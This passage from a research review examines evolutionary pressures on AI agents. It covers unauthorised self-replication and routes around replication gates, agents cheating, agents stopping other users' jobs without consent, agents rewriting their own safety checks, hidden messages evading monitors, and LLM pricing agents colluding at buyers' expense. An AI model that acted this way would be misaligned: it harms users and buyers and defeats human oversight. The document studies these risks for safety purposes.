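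The two sides also disagree about what counts as deception. Boudry thinks that language models mostly produce deceptive text because they continue stories in which deception makes sense. This may be true, but if the people who choose which systems to copy reward deceptive text, they will get more of it, whatever produced it.

### Safe agents in an unsafe population

Developers usually test one system at a time. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows mathematically how a population can break a safety limit even though each member passes its individual checks. The paper covers agents that can create successors, and defines a successor as unauthorised if its creation breaks a rule about reproduction.

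In the simplest case, human control over copying fails without any selection. Suppose monitoring limits each unauthorised copy to half a successor on average, so any line of such copies dies out. Meanwhile, 1,000 authorised agents grow in number by 10% per generation, and one in every 1,000 produces an unauthorised copy each generation. With these invented figures, Cadotte's equations give about 196 unauthorised copies after 50 generations, and their number keeps growing by 10% per generation. Each line still dies out, but the growing authorised population keeps starting new ones. To keep the total down, authorised agents must produce fewer unauthorised copies per agent as their number rises.

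Selection adds another failure. In one of Cadotte's examples, there are two types of agent:

- The low-risk type produces an unauthorised successor at 1% of its opportunities and makes up 90% of the population.
- The high-risk type does so at 51% of its opportunities, makes up the other 10%, and leaves twice as many descendants.

The safety limit is an average of 11%. The population's average starts at 6% and rises to 10.1% after one generation and 16.4% after two, although no agent has changed its behaviour. With ten opportunities per generation, the expected number of unauthorised successors over eight generations is about 22, compared with 4.8 if both types reproduced equally.

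This population can hardly be called individually safe, since one of its types breaks the rule half the time. Limiting every agent to breaking the rule at most 11% of the time would have excluded that type at the start, and selection among the remaining agents could not have raised the average above 11%. Tests should therefore set limits for each type as well as for the average.

Limiting each type of agent separately is not always enough, because agents affect one another. Cadotte proves that two lines of agents that would each die out alone can both grow if each raises the other's rate of reproduction. For example, one line might be good at obtaining passwords and the other at finding computers to run on.

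Changing the rules for copying can also be unsafe, even when each set of rules is safe alone. Suppose that under one set, each agent of type A is replaced by two of type B, and each B is removed. Under another set, each B is replaced by two of type A, and each A is removed. Either set alone wipes out the population within two generations, so an evaluator who tested them separately would approve both. But if the operator starts with a population of type A and alternates between the sets, beginning with the first, the population doubles every generation.

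These proofs use numbers chosen to show that the outcome is possible, and they do not show that real populations of agents behave this way. The evidence is better for the general point that testing agents one at a time can mislead. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated when alone nearly always cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

A single agent can also become less safe after it has been tested. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents in a simulated household that stored their experiences in memory and reused them. Although all the stored experiences came from harmless tasks, attacks on the agents succeeded much more often after the early stages, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. An agent that passed a test at release may therefore need another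 test after it has been used for a while, even if nobody has copied or attacked it.

### Gates, records and thresholds

In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose three kinds of intervention: gating replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures to work against deception and loss of control. Rana and Singh turn the first two into more specific rules. They want developers to check whether a system has five properties that together could allow it to evolve. The table applies their list to the Darwin Gödel Machine and to the arithmetic market in which Pilgrim and colleagues copied profitable agents.

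| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Arithmetic market |
|---|---|---|
| **New copies appear automatically** | Yes | Yes |
| **Changes persist in later copies** | Yes, in code | Yes, in prompts |
| **Something produces variation** | Agents rewrite their own code | A model rewrites prompts |
| **Some variants do better** | Through test scores | Through profit |
| **Agents can act on the outside world** | Very little | No |

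Both systems have the first four properties, and neither currently seems dangerous. The same is probably true of the systems many companies use to automatically test and improve their prompts. The list can help find systems that need a closer look, but most of the risk seems to depend on the fifth property, especially whether an agent can obtain computing power or start new copies without permission.

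Rana and Singh's proposed release rules reflect this. No agent should be able to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant should carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke. Agents should run in sandboxes, an independent system should log their riskier actions, and developers should test in advance whether they can shut an agent down in unfamiliar conditions. These are mostly yes-or-no requirements. The paper gives no numerical limit on, say, the rate of variation, and nobody yet has the data to set one.

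A gate on replication has an advantage over monitoring because it acts before an unauthorised copy exists. In the calculation with 1,000 agents, halving the rate of escape halves the number of unauthorised copies. Monitoring strict enough to stop every unauthorised copy from leaving a successor reduces the number only from about 196 to 107, because new copies keep appearing. But a gate has to cover every route to replication. Cadotte lists copying, branching off an existing system, moving to another computer, designing a successor and passing on working notes. An agent that cannot copy its weights may still write instructions that make another copy of the same model behave as it did.

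The human check on copying also has to stay outside the agent's reach. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that an agent that can rewrite its own structure can also change any safety check built into that structure. They also tested a security scanner that came with Hermes, an open-source framework for self-improving agents. The scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks that used the agent's own self-improvement process. The presence of a safeguard is therefore weak evidence that it protects against this kind of attack.

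Lineage records would list the prompts, memories, tools and fine-tuned parts that went into each variant, and where each came from. They would not prevent faults by themselves, but people could use them to trace a fault and find every other system that inherited it. Researchers used the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine to trace a suspicious score to a specific edit. Lineage records would not show traits that agents pick up from one another's work, as Vaid's agents picked up cheating. Detecting those would require a log of what each agent read.

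A regulator could also use records in the Price equation to see whether a harmful trait was spreading through selection or through changes during copying, and choose a remedy to match.

### Who could enforce the rules on open models?

A developer that runs its own models can apply all these rules, because it controls the computers every copy runs on. It loses that control once it publishes a model's weights. It can still revoke a signature, but other people's copies will keep running. Users can delete the lineage record, remove the safeguards or train the model for something else, and a rule that binds only the original developer will not apply to them.

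Others would therefore have to do most of the enforcement. Cadotte notes that hosts and networks affect which agents get the chance to replicate. Cloud companies could refuse to rent computers to unsupervised agents, and sites that distribute models could require lineage records for the models they list. Banks and online services could accept only agents with a valid signature. Each measure would make unauthorised copies less fit without anyone having to find and delete them.

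Such measures would work best against large models, which need a lot of expensive hardware, and worst against small ones that run on a home computer. They would also need wide adoption, since an agent refused by one cloud company can try another. If only some providers check, the agents that keep running will tend to be the ones that found a provider that doesn't.

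## Can agents be designed so that cooperation survives competition?

Limits on replication determine which agents can multiply, but not how those agents treat each other. To encourage competing agents to cooperate, people can change the agents' goals or how they learn, or leave the goals alone and use rules to change what agents gain by cheating. Under selection, agents that give up payoff to help others tend to become less common than agents that don't. Changing the rules has an advantage here, because selection will spread cooperation if the rules give cooperators higher payoffs.

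The right change also depends on why cooperation fails. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- Conflict: agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people need them to compete.

It also lists seven conditions that can lead to these failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, a lack of trust or binding commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and weak security.

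Making agents kinder does not fix miscoordination. In one experiment from the same work, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. They lacked a shared convention, even though both had the goal of letting the vehicle through.

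### Changing the agents

One way to change an agent is to make it value its partner's payoff. Suppose each point the partner earns is worth θ points to the agent, on top of its own payoff. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

- Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3θ and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates if θ is above 2/3.
- Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5θ and defecting is worth 1 + θ, so the agent cooperates if θ is above 1/4.

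An agent whose concern for its partner (θ) is above 2/3 cooperates whatever its partner does. At θ = 1/2, the agent cooperates with defectors but defects against cooperators, because when it cooperates with a defector, it gives up 1 point and its partner gains 4, while with a cooperator it gives up 2 and its partner gains only 3.

A cheat can beat the altruistic agent by defecting, earning 5 while the altruist earns 0. By the altruist's measure this is a partial success, but operators copy the agents that earn the most.

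*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that simulated agents also cooperated more when designers made them more patient or more averse to unequal payoffs, but it says designers probably cannot always adjust agents' goals. Tewolde and colleagues similarly caution that prompts and training that encourage language models to cooperate help only if users or developers choose to apply them.

Conditional cooperators such as Tit for Tat are harder to exploit than unconditional ones, but a cheater can still return under a new name, claim its defections were accidents, or defect in a round that only it knows is the last.

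Designers can also change how an agent learns. An ordinary learner treats its partner's behaviour as fixed, so defecting always looks better. A learner that uses "opponent shaping" also estimates how its move will change what its partner learns to do, so it can account for how defecting now would worsen later rounds. Advantage Alignment, the training rule that Piche and colleagues tried, is an opponent-shaping method.

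Opponent shaping fails against a partner that doesn't learn, such as an extortioner with a fixed strategy. A cheat could also use it to train a partner to give in, if the cheat can predict how that partner learns.

### Changing the rules

Sanctions are the simplest rule to analyse. Suppose an authority fines every defection *F* points. If the other agent cooperates, defecting yields 5 − *F* and cooperating yields 3, so cooperating is better when the fine exceeds 2. If the other agent defects, defecting yields 1 − *F* and cooperating yields 0, so cooperating is better when the fine exceeds 1. A fine of more than 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does.

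If the authority detects only half of all defections, the average penalty is *F*/2, so the fine must exceed 4. If it detects one in ten, the fine must exceed 20.

Mistakes by the authority raise the required fine further. If it catches half of defections but also wrongly fines one cooperator in ten, the average penalty is only 0.4*F* higher for defecting than for cooperating. The fine must then exceed 5, and each cooperator loses an average of more than half a point a round to false accusations. Starting with small fines and raising them for repeat offenders, as in the communities the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied, would reduce the harm from these mistakes.

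An agent that cheats can avoid a fine by hiding the defection or by having too few points to pay. A program with a balance of 3 points cannot pay a fine of 20, and its operator can replace it with a copy under another name. Requiring each agent to deposit at least the amount of the fine before it trades prevents the second kind of evasion.

Contracts let the agents set their own penalty for defection, which goes to the injured party. Suppose two agents agree that anyone who defects gives the other 3 points. A lone defector then gets 5 − 3 = 2, and its partner gets 0 + 3 = 3. If both defect, the transfers cancel and each gets 1. Cooperating therefore yields 3 whatever the partner does, while defecting yields 2 or 1.

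A cheating agent may refuse to sign a contract, or sign it and then not pay. It can also look for a harmful action that the contract doesn't mention. The Hayek machine's property rights closed this gap by making agents bear the cost of any damage.

A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of agents that choose to delegate to it. Suppose it publishes a rule that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for the delegating agent if only one does. An agent that delegates earns 3 against another delegator, 1 against a defector and 5 against an unconditional cooperator. An agent that defects directly earns 1, 1 and 5 against the same opponents. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting directly, and it is better when the other agent also delegates. The arrangement doesn't require detecting or fining defectors. A cheat would have to corrupt the mediator or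 make a second move outside it.

Reputation supports cooperation through indirect reciprocity, one of Nowak's mechanisms, and requires agents to have lasting identities. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests giving agents unique identifiers, though it warns that an agent can build a reputation for carrying out threats. Cheats can abandon an identity that has a bad reputation, get allies to praise them, or earn a good record on small deals and then cheat on a large one.

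Tewolde and colleagues compared these rules by giving six language models selfish goals in four social dilemmas. The models proposed and voted on the terms of the mediators and contracts. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models captured, first with all six equally common, then after replicator dynamics had made the highest-earning models more common.

| Rule | Equal mix of models | After selection |
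|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation, based on a partner's own record** | 32% | Not tested |
| **Reputation, with the records of past partners too** | 23% | Not tested |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

Without a rule, most of the small gain probably came from GPT-4o, an older model that still cooperated about half the time in most games, and selection removed it. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection pushed cooperation almost to its maximum. Reputation did surprisingly badly. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners with no record, and more detailed records made the results worse.

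This is good evidence that selection can favour cooperation under suitable rules, but the simulation enforced those rules perfectly, so no model could break a contract, bribe a mediator or change its name. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that each type of rule can sustain cooperation among rational agents, but that universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the rules don't guarantee cooperation.

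### Programs that read each other's code

Programs that can read each other's source code before they play can cooperate even in a single round. The oldest such program, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to itself and defects otherwise.

Suppose Alice and Bob each submit the same program for one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, so each player gets 3. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and Bob gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by replacing their program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

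The program also does well under selection. If it makes up a share *p* of a population and everyone else defects, it earns 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, while defectors earn 1. It therefore earns more than defectors however small its share, whereas Tit for Tat does so only above a threshold share.

However, the program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. If a population is split equally between two such versions, each earns 2 on average instead of 3.

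*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces the comparison with a proof. A program of this kind cooperates if it can prove from the code that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs might seem bound to wait for each other forever, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows otherwise. It states that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate":

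1. If the statement were provable, each program would find the proof.
2. Each would then cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both programs do cooperate.

The two programs need not have identical code, and neither cooperates with an opponent that defects. Real programs cannot search for proofs indefinitely, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes DupocBot, a version with a limited search that also reaches mutual cooperation in equilibrium.

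A cheat could defeat any of these programs by showing one program and running another, so somebody has to verify which code is running. Language models are harder to verify, because nobody can prove from a model's weights how it will behave. One way around this is to have the model write a short program that plays on its behalf. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested this and found that models wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. The same skill could help a program identify and exploit opponents that always cooperate.

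### Teams of language-model agents

Agents that share a budget or a calendar often have no enforceable contract. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested such cases in 77 scenarios where several users wanted more than a shared resource could provide. It compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for two models when the teams could exchange messages.

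| | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget: share of best possible value** | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Software release queue: share of best possible value** | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Full clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked** | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, where assistants arranged group meals and trips, a single agent honoured a user's particular request about twice as often as a team did.

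The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents running GPT-5.6 or Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a better total can come at one user's expense.

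Among the personal assistants, the problem was timing. Other agents nearly always sent the user's request to the agent placing the order, but the request reached that agent's working text before the order in only 47–67% of cases.

Each problem had its own remedy. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% for running them again. Letting only a team leader place the order fixed 47%, about the same as rerunning them. With the computing budget, however, having a leader rank jobs by value let teams serving four or eight users outperform the single agent. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent.

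Separate agents therefore don't have to do worse than a single agent. The single agent's advantage comes partly from receiving every request, which leaves it with no rivals to cooperate with. People with opposed interests may not accept that arrangement, because whoever runs the agent can influence whose job has to wait.

Teams can also fail when every agent has the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a manager and eight coding agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. This was impossible because catching enough cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each. Even with the rest discharged at $500 each, the average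 would be at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

Teams accepted more missed cases than a single agent running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and the difference was 5 points or less with two weaker models. But more capable models do not always have larger gaps. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

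Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own parts of the program, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed sick patients, or fix it. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank by 84%.

A group chat helped some models, but not reliably. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. One likely reason is that agents can easily leave a duty to others when everyone shares it. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with written safety requirements from the manager.

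These results come only from Claude models. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well for the news recommender. The agents also had no rival owners and gained nothing by neglecting safety. A safety lead might achieve much less among competitors, who could refuse to give it access or try to influence it.

### Cooperation at buyers' expense

All these methods help a group of agents do better together, but none protects people outside the group. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their results could help agents collude.

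Suppose two firms sell the same product at a unit cost of 10, and the price is 100 minus the total quantity they sell. If one firm sells *q*, the other earns the most profit by selling (90 − *q*)/2. When each sells 30, neither can earn more by changing only its own quantity. If the firms collude to maximise their joint profit, they sell 22.5 each. Buyers' surplus is the most buyers would be willing to pay for what they buy, minus what they do pay.

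| | Competing | Colluding |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantity per firm** | 30 | 22.5 |
| **Price** | 40 | 55 |
| **Profit per firm** | 30 × 30 = 900 | 22.5 × 45 = 1,012.5 |
| **Buyers' surplus** | ½ × 60 × 60 = 1,800 | ½ × 45 × 45 = 1,012.5 |

The firms gain 225 between them, while buyers lose 787.5. The difference of 562.5 is value lost from sales that no longer take place.

The firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma of their own. If one keeps to 22.5 and the other cheats by selling 33.75, the cheater earns about 1,139 and the other firm about 759. Anything that makes cooperation last can therefore keep prices high. For example, if each firm responds to cheating by competing forever after, colluding is more profitable than cheating as long as the chance of another round is above about 53%.

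Pricing programs can learn to collude without anyone arranging it. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which prices earn the most, learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) explains that such collusion is fragile because each program has adapted to the partner it trained with, so a new rival can disrupt the collusion.

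Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer then tested whether language models, which don't need that long training, would also collude. They claim to be the first to study this experimentally, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Their agents also charged more than the competitive price, and innocuous phrases in the prompt changed how much more they charged.

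There is also some evidence from real markets. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. According to a study summarised in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. One would expect this if the algorithms had learned to collude, though margins alone cannot show how the algorithms raised them.

Automatically improving agents' prompts can make their collusion steadier. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two GPT-5.2 agents set prices for 30 periods in each of four simulated markets. The agents saw each other's prices but could not exchange messages. Another language model then read the records and rewrote the instructions both agents used, and the cycle ran three times.

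Even without these instructions, the sellers charged more than the competitive price. Rewriting the instructions hardly changed their total profit, but it made prices more stable and brought each seller's profit closer to the monopoly level. The effect carried over to four new markets. To an investigator looking for a conspiracy, the final instructions would read like ordinary business advice. They advised sellers to keep a steady discount relative to their rival, avoid matching its price exactly, and return to a lower price when a higher one drove customers away.

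However, Tian's sellers were not fully independent, because the same optimiser wrote instructions for both to raise their combined profit.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) followed two Gemini Pro agents round by round in a simpler quantity game. The payoffs match those of two firms that have no costs and sell at a price of 15 minus their total output. Such firms would sell 5 units each if they competed and 3.75 each if they colluded. Both agents started at 5. One cut its output to 4 and then 3.75, and the other followed. By the fifth round both sold 3.75, which raised each agent's profit from 25 to about 28.1.

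When the researchers made one agent sell 5.625 units, the second returned to selling 5. After the first agent cut its output, the second went back to 3.75. Near the end of the game, the agents began to defect.

Yao and colleagues call joint restraint the social optimum because their game counts only the agents' payoffs. In a market with buyers, the same cut in output would reduce buyers' surplus from 50 to about 28. The prompts also affected whether agents cooperated. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit competed as theory predicts. In a related bidding game, the researchers used the cooperative prompt to advise agents to signal with low bids and punish exploitation, so they had suggested some of the cooperation themselves.

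### Allowing cooperation but not collusion

The information that helps agents cooperate also helps them collude. In the study by Yao and colleagues, groups of more than two agents cooperated when they could see each other's actions, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. A platform could therefore give full records to agents working on a shared task, but show rival sellers only totals. Restricting sellers to totals is harder in shops, because buyers need to see individual prices and a seller's agent can pose as a buyer.

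Platforms can also restrict messages between rivals, but reading the messages may not be enough to catch hidden signals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26% of the time. Automatically rewording messages could destroy some hidden signals while keeping the meaning. Hidden messages would also matter outside markets, since many safety methods rely on one AI system to check another.

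Collusion is harder when there are more sellers and when they differ from one another. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three language-model sellers that valued future profits raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%. Collusion did not last when a Q-learning program competed against a language model. Keeping rival sellers from sharing an optimiser would preserve some of this variety.

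Telling agents not to collude is less effective than enforcing a rule against it. *Sticky Collusion* cites one set of markets where firms compete on quantity, in which a rule in the prompt was unreliable but an enforced rule worked. In other experiments, collusion fell when agents had to forfeit a deposit if caught. A single seller could also break up collusion by using a "no-regret" strategy, which adjusts until no fixed choice would have done noticeably better in hindsight.

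To deter collusion, as with defection, a fine must exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection. In the two-firm example, each firm gains 112.5 per period by colluding, so the fine must exceed 225 per period if a regulator detects half of the cases, or 1,125 if it detects one in ten.

A more general rule would allow agents to cooperate only if they compensate any outsiders they harm. This rule would permit a contract against defection if it affects only its two signatories. The colluding firms would gain 225 but owe their buyers 787.5, so they would do better to compete. Somebody other than the firms would have to measure the buyers' loss, because the firms would have an incentive to understate it.

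## How do these dangers compare with those of firms, states and other human institutions?

Firms fixed prices long before they used software to do it, and states have raced to build weapons without learning algorithms. If competition already spreads harmful practices among human institutions, AI may add little that is new. Knowing how selection acts on institutions helps in judging this, and economists have written about that subject since at least 1950.

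### Firms that survive without knowing why

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists can do without their usual assumption that firms maximise profit. He reasoned that no firm can know in advance which action will maximise its profit, but that only profitable firms survive, whatever their intentions.

In Alchian's example, travellers drive out of Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic pattern changes, although no traveller has changed course.

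If wages rise, every businessman in a survey may truthfully say that he has not adjusted his workforce. The average firm will still come to use less labour, because firms that already used less have lower costs and survive more often. An industry's average safety spending could fall in the same way, even if every manager truthfully reported no cuts.

Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter turned similar ideas into working models in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). The firms in these models follow routines, which are settled ways of producing, investing and looking for better methods. Firms with profitable routines expand, and others copy them or search for better routines.

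Market selection among firms is weaker than it sounds. The economist Milton Friedman argued that it would leave only firms that behave as if they maximised profit. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls testing this claim in simple models and finding that it depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. This is a reason for caution about claims that markets weed out every careless firm or every scrupulous one.

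### How honest researchers can spread poor methods

The most detailed case of harmful selection in a human institution concerns science. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argue that research methods meet Darwin's conditions for natural selection. Methods vary between laboratories, students and admirers adopt them, and researchers whose methods produce more publications get more of the jobs that let them pass those methods on.

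Their model has 100 laboratories. Each has a level of effort *e*, between 1 and 100, which measures how rigorous its methods are, and a power *W*, which is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Rigour takes time, so in each time step a laboratory starts a new study with probability

*h* = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*.

Rigour also prevents false positives, which are findings of effects that don't exist. A false hypothesis produces a positive result with probability

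α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

In the model, one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. The table applies these formulas to laboratories with a power of 0.8 over 100 time steps, leaving out replications.

| Effort | Papers published | False papers | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **75** | 7.8 | 2.8 | 36% |
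| **15** | 19.9 | 13.8 | 69% |
| **1** | 68 | 60 | 88% |

At the end of each time step, one laboratory closes and another founds a successor, which inherits the founder's methods with small random changes. The founder is the laboratory with the highest payoff, mostly from publications, in a random sample of ten. Nobody in the model cheats or adjusts their methods to get ahead. Still, when Smaldino and McElreath held power constant and let effort evolve from a starting level of 75, effort fell and false discoveries multiplied.

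Replication, in which laboratories repeat published studies to check them, did not prevent this, even under very favourable conditions. Effort still collapsed when journals accepted every replication and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Requiring half of all studies to be replications only slowed the decline.

To see why with rough numbers, suppose each paper earns 1 point and each false paper has a 5% chance of a failed replication, which loses the laboratory 100 points. A careless laboratory with 20 papers, 14 of them false, averages 20 − 0.05 × 14 × 100 = −50 points. A careful one with 8 papers, 3 of them false, averages −7, so carelessness lowers the average score. But 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, of careless laboratories have no failed replications and keep all 20 points. Because the best of ten laboratories founds a new one, most of the next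 generation comes from the lucky careless ones.

Smaldino and McElreath looked for evidence from real science in 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1962. This supports their argument less than it may seem to, because their model predicts that methods get worse, not just that they fail to improve. Something presumably kept the methods from getting worse, and the paper suggests possible explanations, such as committees that read a candidate's work and the esteem of colleagues.

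Still, the arithmetic market is a close parallel. Agents that wrote little prospered there because nobody charged them for wrong answers, much as laboratories that check little prosper because journals and universities count papers. Harm that spreads by copying, without anyone planning it, is therefore not peculiar to AI.

### Does competition make people behave worse?

People can also change their conduct under competitive pressure, without anyone replacing them. The economist Andrei Shleifer made the best-known argument that competition has this effect in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004). If a firm cuts its costs by employing children or bribing a customs official, it can lower its prices, and more scrupulous rivals must then do the same or lose customers. A firm with little competition can more easily afford to avoid such practices. Conduct that people blame on greed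 may therefore owe a good deal to competition. But Shleifer also argued that competition makes societies richer and that richer people are more willing to pay for ethical behaviour, so he did not conclude that competition is bad for morals overall.

Experiments on whether competition affects moral behavior had given conflicting answers, partly because each research team measured competition and morality in its own way. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited teams to design an online experiment with one competitive and one non-competitive condition. They received 95 designs, picked 45 at random to run, and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to them.

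On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147), which is a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the competitive condition would behave worse than a random person from the other condition about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Results varied between designs by more than chance can explain, so a single experiment could have suggested harm, benefit or no effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.185, about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly a third of reasonable designs. The researchers found some evidence of harm in the half of the designs that other teams had rated lower for quality, and none in the higher-rated half.

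This small effect is on a different scale from the large percentages in studies of language models, such as the 188.6% rise in disinformation that El and Zou report, so setting them side by side doesn't show that competition corrupts AI far more than people. An effect of 0.085 standard deviations could be a rise in misconduct from 50% to 54%, an increase of about a twelfth, or from 1.7% to 3%, an increase of about three quarters. The rise in El and Zou's experiment, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, comes to about 0.18 standard deviations. The comparison is also limited because the behaviours were different.

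A more basic difference is that participants in the human experiments competed only briefly, and nobody copied the winners or dismissed the losers, whereas El and Zou trained their models on the messages that won. A fairer human comparison would be a sales department after several years of promoting whoever sold most. We can also infer little about selection from competition's small effect on individual conduct, since Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories deteriorated even though no researcher in them behaved worse than before.

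### A race in which caution can lose

The companies that build AI also compete with one another. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists this race as one of four main sources of catastrophic risk. It argues that pressure from rivals could push companies and states to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in nobody's interest.

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a simplified race of this kind in an experiment. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, then had language models play it. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves them forward 1.5 steps. If both are safe, each earns 1 point that round, and if both are unsafe, each earns 2. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 points and the safe company earns 0.6.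 The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round.

The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the two split the prize if they are level. But a winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned. The chance of a setback is the race's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe. A company that finishes behind does not face this risk.

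The table shows what a company earns on average in a nine-round race, the expected length, if each side sticks to one choice throughout.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe, against a safe rival** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Unsafe, against a safe rival** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| **Safe, against an unsafe rival** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Unsafe, against an unsafe rival** | 61 | 27 | 7 |

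At the lowest risk, a company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, and two unsafe companies do slightly better than two safe ones. At the higher risks, a company does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is safe or unsafe.

Even then, a company facing a rival that is always safe needs only one unsafe round to finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. At the 90% level, this carries a 10% chance of a setback and raises the company's average earnings from 59 points to about 99. Restraint can therefore last only if rivals notice unsafe rounds and respond to them.

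Simulated evolution of four simple strategies predicts unsafe choices in 99%, 98% and 2% of cases at the three risk levels. People did not behave like this, and showed no clear difference between the two higher levels. Over the first five rounds, they chose the unsafe option 56% of the time on average. Among the models, the rate ranged from 17% to 83%. It was lower than the human average for GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%), and higher for three Gemini models (73% to 83%).

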